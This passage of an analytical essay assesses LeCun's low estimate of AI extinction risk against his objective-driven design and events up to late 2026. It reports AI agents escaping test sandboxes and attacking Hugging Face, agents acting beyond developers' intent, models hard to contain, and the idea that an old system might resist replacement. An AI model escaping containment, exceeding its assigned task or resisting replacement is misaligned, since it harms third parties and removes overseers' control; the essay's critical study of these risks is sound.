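Limiting a robot to short tasks would weaken its reasons to gain power. But the design LeCun published three years later is more open-ended, since the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise its intrinsic cost "over the long run". LeCun also says there that the intrinsic cost must be closed to outside modification, to stop the system drifting towards bad behaviour. That makes it harder to add a term the designers left out. They could include it in a new version, but the old version might have a reason to resist being replaced.

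His point about safeguards is better, because a large enough penalty for interfering with people does stop the coffee robot from locking them out. Russell's example therefore shows that safety depends on the designers having thought of the right terms, not that every such machine would be dangerous. Byrnes says nobody has solved the problem of finding those terms.

### How much of the design exists

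In 2023 LeCun said of his design, "we don't know if it works". By late 2026 researchers had built parts of it. The most developed part is the world model, for which LeCun favours a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts a summary of what will happen instead of every pixel. Before he left Meta, his colleagues used a JEPA called V-JEPA 2 to plan simple movements for a robot arm. The objective was to minimise the distance between the predicted scene and a picture of the goal.

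AMI Labs says its systems will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails", but it reports no tests of these guardrails in its public statement. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA approach but showed that current models were still brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a machine-made summary of a TechCrunch report. The company may have tested guardrails privately, but outsiders cannot yet judge any results.

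Other researchers have tested a related approach, in which a model predicts the consequences of an AI agent's actions and blocks or changes the dangerous ones. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) did this in simulated driving, online shopping and AI-assistant tasks. Its guardrails improved both safety and task performance compared with ones that only flag and block bad outputs. But training them required simulators that could reliably distinguish safe outcomes from unsafe ones, and many tasks have no such simulator. *SafePred* (2026), which protects agents that operate computers, reported safety scores above 97.6% on its benchmarks.

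*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that the benefit of predictive guardrails varied between models and environments, and that the guardrails could stop agents from completing their tasks and cost much more to run. All this work is encouraging for the general idea, but it provides little evidence about LeCun's version. *SafePred* and the November study put guardrails around LLM agents, the kind of system LeCun wants to replace, and none of the three studies tested an AI smarter than the people overseeing it.

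### What an asteroid-sized risk would require

On the illustrative assumptions used earlier, the chance of losing control of superhuman AI this century would have to be below 1 in 50,000 for the extinction risk to be as low as an asteroid's. Testing alone could hardly establish that. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 50,000 trials, developers would need about 150,000 independent trials without a failure. Even that result would apply only to one system in situations like those tested, and a superhuman AI might make millions of decisions a day.

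Developers would therefore need strong theoretical reasons, as well as test results, to trust the design. They would have to show that the guardrails heavily penalize catastrophic plans that nobody has thought of, and that the system avoids acting when its world model is unreliable. LeCun's own list of unsolved problems includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans when the model is uncertain.

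Other people would also have to keep the guardrails in place. LeCun wants the most important AI systems to be open source, with shared guardrails and users around the world adapting them. Anyone who has the code could easily change an intrinsic cost that the AI itself cannot change. LeCun answers that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down any evil AI. Byrnes replies in *Munk AI debate* that such policing works only if the good side has powerful AIs it can control, so it cannot replace a solution to the control problem.

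Even a perfect design would not be enough if someone else built superhuman AI first by another method. Suppose there is a 1% chance of that, and a 1% chance that people then lose control of it. The combined risk is 1 in 10,000, five times the threshold, even if LeCun's own system never fails. His estimate therefore also depends on his forecast that LLMs will never become superhuman.

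## LeCun's predictions and what has happened since 2023

LeCun made that forecast about LLMs to The Hub in June 2023. In the same interview he predicted that AI would improve gradually, that developers would contain it and stop if they could not make it safe, and that defenders would have better AI than attackers. His low estimate relies on all four predictions, which can now be compared with three and a half years of events.

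### The bet against LLMs

LeCun told The Hub that "within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear". An autoregressive model generates text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the text so far. He expected LLMs to be replaced by systems that were easier to control and could reason and plan. The five years run out in June 2028, so his prediction could still come true. But LLMs remain the basis of the leading chatbots and of the agents that carry out long tasks on computers.

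They can also do far more than they could in 2023. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version and discussed it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

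None of this has changed LeCun's mind. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS". In Seoul in October, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he accepted that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, but said this was because those tasks involve predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is much less predictable. He pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

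LeCun has some support from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), in which Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

This is a real weakness, but we can infer little from it about the risk. An AI that can't clear a table could still write software, break into computers or do AI research. LeCun's evidence is strongest for physical tasks, and the skills he concedes to AI, coding and mathematics, are the ones AI research needs most.

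People may also disagree in 2028 about whether LeCun was right. Since 2023, developers have trained LLMs to reason at length before they answer and connected them to other software, so LeCun could say they are no longer the kind of system he meant. A fair test would be whether the leading systems still produce their output one piece at a time. At present they do, and they have gained some of the ability to reason and plan that he expected only from their replacements.

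LeCun could win the bet and still be wrong in his low estimate of extinction risk. Byrnes also considers LLMs a dead end, but he wrote in *Munk AI debate* that he believes AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, because researchers are trying many other routes to human-level AI, including the one LeCun is working on.

LeCun's claim would be harder to defend if scaling up LLMs did produce human-level AI, because he told The Hub that such AI would be "intrinsically unsafe". At an event in Seoul, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ, he acknowledged that users can talk LLMs into ignoring their restrictions and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain their behaviour completely. He hopes that objective-driven systems will do better, because they would check safety constraints before acting. Park Ji-eun reported a milder remark about fine-tuning from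 the same event, which on its own sounds like a retreat from what he told The Hub.

The two remarks are consistent. Fine-tuning makes dangerous behaviour rarer but can't rule it out. That may be good enough for a chatbot whose worst answers do limited harm, but LeCun never said it would be good enough for a machine more capable than people. If he is wrong about LLMs and they do reach human level, then by his own account the first human-level AI will be a kind that nobody knows how to make safe. He would need to be extremely sure that LLMs can't reach that level to put the total risk as low as an asteroid's, and their progress since 2023 is a reason to be less sure.

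### Gradual progress

LeCun told The Hub that superhuman AI was "not going to be an event", though he expected computing to keep growing exponentially until it reached physical limits and levelled off. He said the growth seemed to be lasting longer than people had first expected. When he repeated the argument in Seoul, he added that the improvement is spread across many separate fields.

The best recent evidence for LeCun's view comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability rose steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational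 investment.

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time a research project needs, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, still takes as long as before. The project therefore takes 70% + 3% = 73% of the original time, so research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI later made the other work ten times faster too, the whole project would take a tenth of the original time. Steady progress today is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do the rest of the work.

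OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These uneven results fit LeCun's point about separate fields, though the doubling in seven months favors his opponents' case.

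The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. That estimate is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's report, though labs may differ. But by the end of November, DeepMind's own chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

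The group's forecasts also change a lot. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These changes are a reason not to rely heavily on the new dates, but they don't justify confidence in much later ones.

So far LeCun has been right that nobody would switch on a superintelligence overnight. But his argument for safety also depends on developers having enough time, between the first worrying signs and a system they can't control, to notice the problem and fix it. Suppose that at today's pace it would take five years to get from AI that matches the best researchers to AI that far exceeds them. If AI made research ten times faster, the same progress would take six months. Every step would still be gradual, but developers who needed a year to test each new generation would fall behind.

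### Containing AI, or stopping

LeCun's case for safety relies on sandboxes and on developers' willingness to stop. He told the BBC in June 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it", TechSpot reported.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox where the company was testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) notes that agents tested by Anthropic, Google and Meta also acted beyond their developers' intent that year.

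LeCun blamed poor engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity and that such incidents were "totally preventable".

LeCun is probably right that better engineering would have prevented the attack. His claim that the agents did what they were asked is less reassuring, because OpenAI had asked them to exploit software in a test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. Bengio and Byrnes have been warning about AI that pursues the goal it was given by means its developers never intended. An AI can do this without malice or a wish to dominate, so LeCun's account of the incident is compatible with their warnings.

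Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report cited by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

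Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun about a lot, but he called OpenAI's conduct the nightmare he had been warning about for three years. Like LeCun, he says that the agents do what their developers program them to do, and in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he had told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. One can think extinction very unlikely and still conclude that companies under commercial pressure will ignore warnings. LeCun had argued that developers have no incentive to build dangerous machines because nobody would want them, but having a release date to meet gave OpenAI enough incentive to run a dangerous test.

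Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI paused training for the second time in September, after agents again escaped from a secure environment. This fits LeCun's view better than what came before, because the company stopped when it saw a problem, much as he had predicted. But the security upgrades it had already made after the Hugging Face attack weren't good enough. Restarting after a repair is safe only if the developer has judged the repair correctly.

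Competition makes it harder to stop for long. In January, Bengio said that competitive pressure drives leading companies on and that they believe they have to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI (Fortune, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to moderate the pace at which they improve their models. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the proposal the right direction. Two days later, Kwon (권, 2026) warned in *앞에선 AI속도조절 한목소리…뒤에선 'IPO·주도권' 복잡한 셈법* that rivalry between the United States and China might reduce the proposal to a slogan.

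In Seoul, LeCun argued against slowing AI development and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. This doesn't contradict his prediction, since he thinks today's AI is too weak to justify a slowdown. But his opposition shows a problem with relying on developers to stop when they see danger. The heads of several leading companies said they saw reason to slow down, and LeCun thought they were mistaken. If experts disagree this much about the evidence, some developers will probably continue after others would have stopped.

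By late November the doubts had spread to the companies' staff. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. LeCun had promised that developers would not build what they couldn't make safe, but both companies had already built these models. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic said that it does not make the model safe, and the July attack started inside a company, during a test.

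The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, found that today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. They would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. The report came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack. In September, Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that autonomous agents were the main threat (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). Even so, a company temporarily losing control of some agents is very different from humanity permanently losing control of AI.

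LeCun can therefore say that these were the small, early accidents he expected, and that developers will learn from them as aircraft engineers did. That is a reasonable reading, but it means the risk is low only if developers learn well enough, and the second escape is a bad sign. Hassabis warned in October of a serious security incident within two years if safeguards on agents remain inadequate, according to Park Jin-hyung (박진형, 2026), in *구글 딥마인드 “2년 내 대형 AI 보안사고 우려…국제 표준 시급”*.

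### Attackers and defenders

Some people would misuse even an AI that worked perfectly. LeCun accepted in 2023 that this was a legitimate concern, but expected good people to have the stronger AI because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". His example was social media, where companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. In Seoul he similarly said that AI may favour cybersecurity defenders in the long run because they have more resources and can share what they learn more openly.

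Tegmark's objection, which he gave to The Hub before the debate, is that many people want to do harm, such as mass shooters who try to kill as many people as they can. If such a person had a superintelligent AI that always obeyed its owner, the result could be catastrophic even though the AI was working as designed. He also worried that AI could do a year's worth of research in hours, which would make developing a biological weapon much faster.

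Having better AI is not always enough to protect the defender. A software company can sometimes release a fix within hours of discovering an attack, but a new disease can spread while people are still making and distributing a vaccine. Moderating social media is even easier, because companies can miss many harmful posts without anything irreversible happening. If people made 1,000 attempts this century to use AI to kill everyone, the total risk would stay below 1 in a million only if the attempts had, on average, less than a 1 in a billion chance of success.

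Killing everyone, however, is extremely difficult. Mitchell told The Hub that misuse was the only one of her opponents' scenarios she found plausible, but that an attacker would have to get through society's many layers of protection. This is a better argument for a low extinction risk than LeCun's, because it doesn't require defenders to win every time. It would support a much lower estimate for extinction than for a terrible attack that most people survived.

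LeCun's version also depends on defenders staying ahead of attackers, which is harder if developers give their best models away, as he wants them to. Attackers could then start with the same AI, so the defenders' advantage would have to come from their greater numbers, money and computing power.

Byrnes's objection to LeCun's "AI police" also applies here. If nobody knows how to control powerful AI, the defenders' AI is a second source of danger. The July attack was a mild example, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies, and no criminal had told them to do it.
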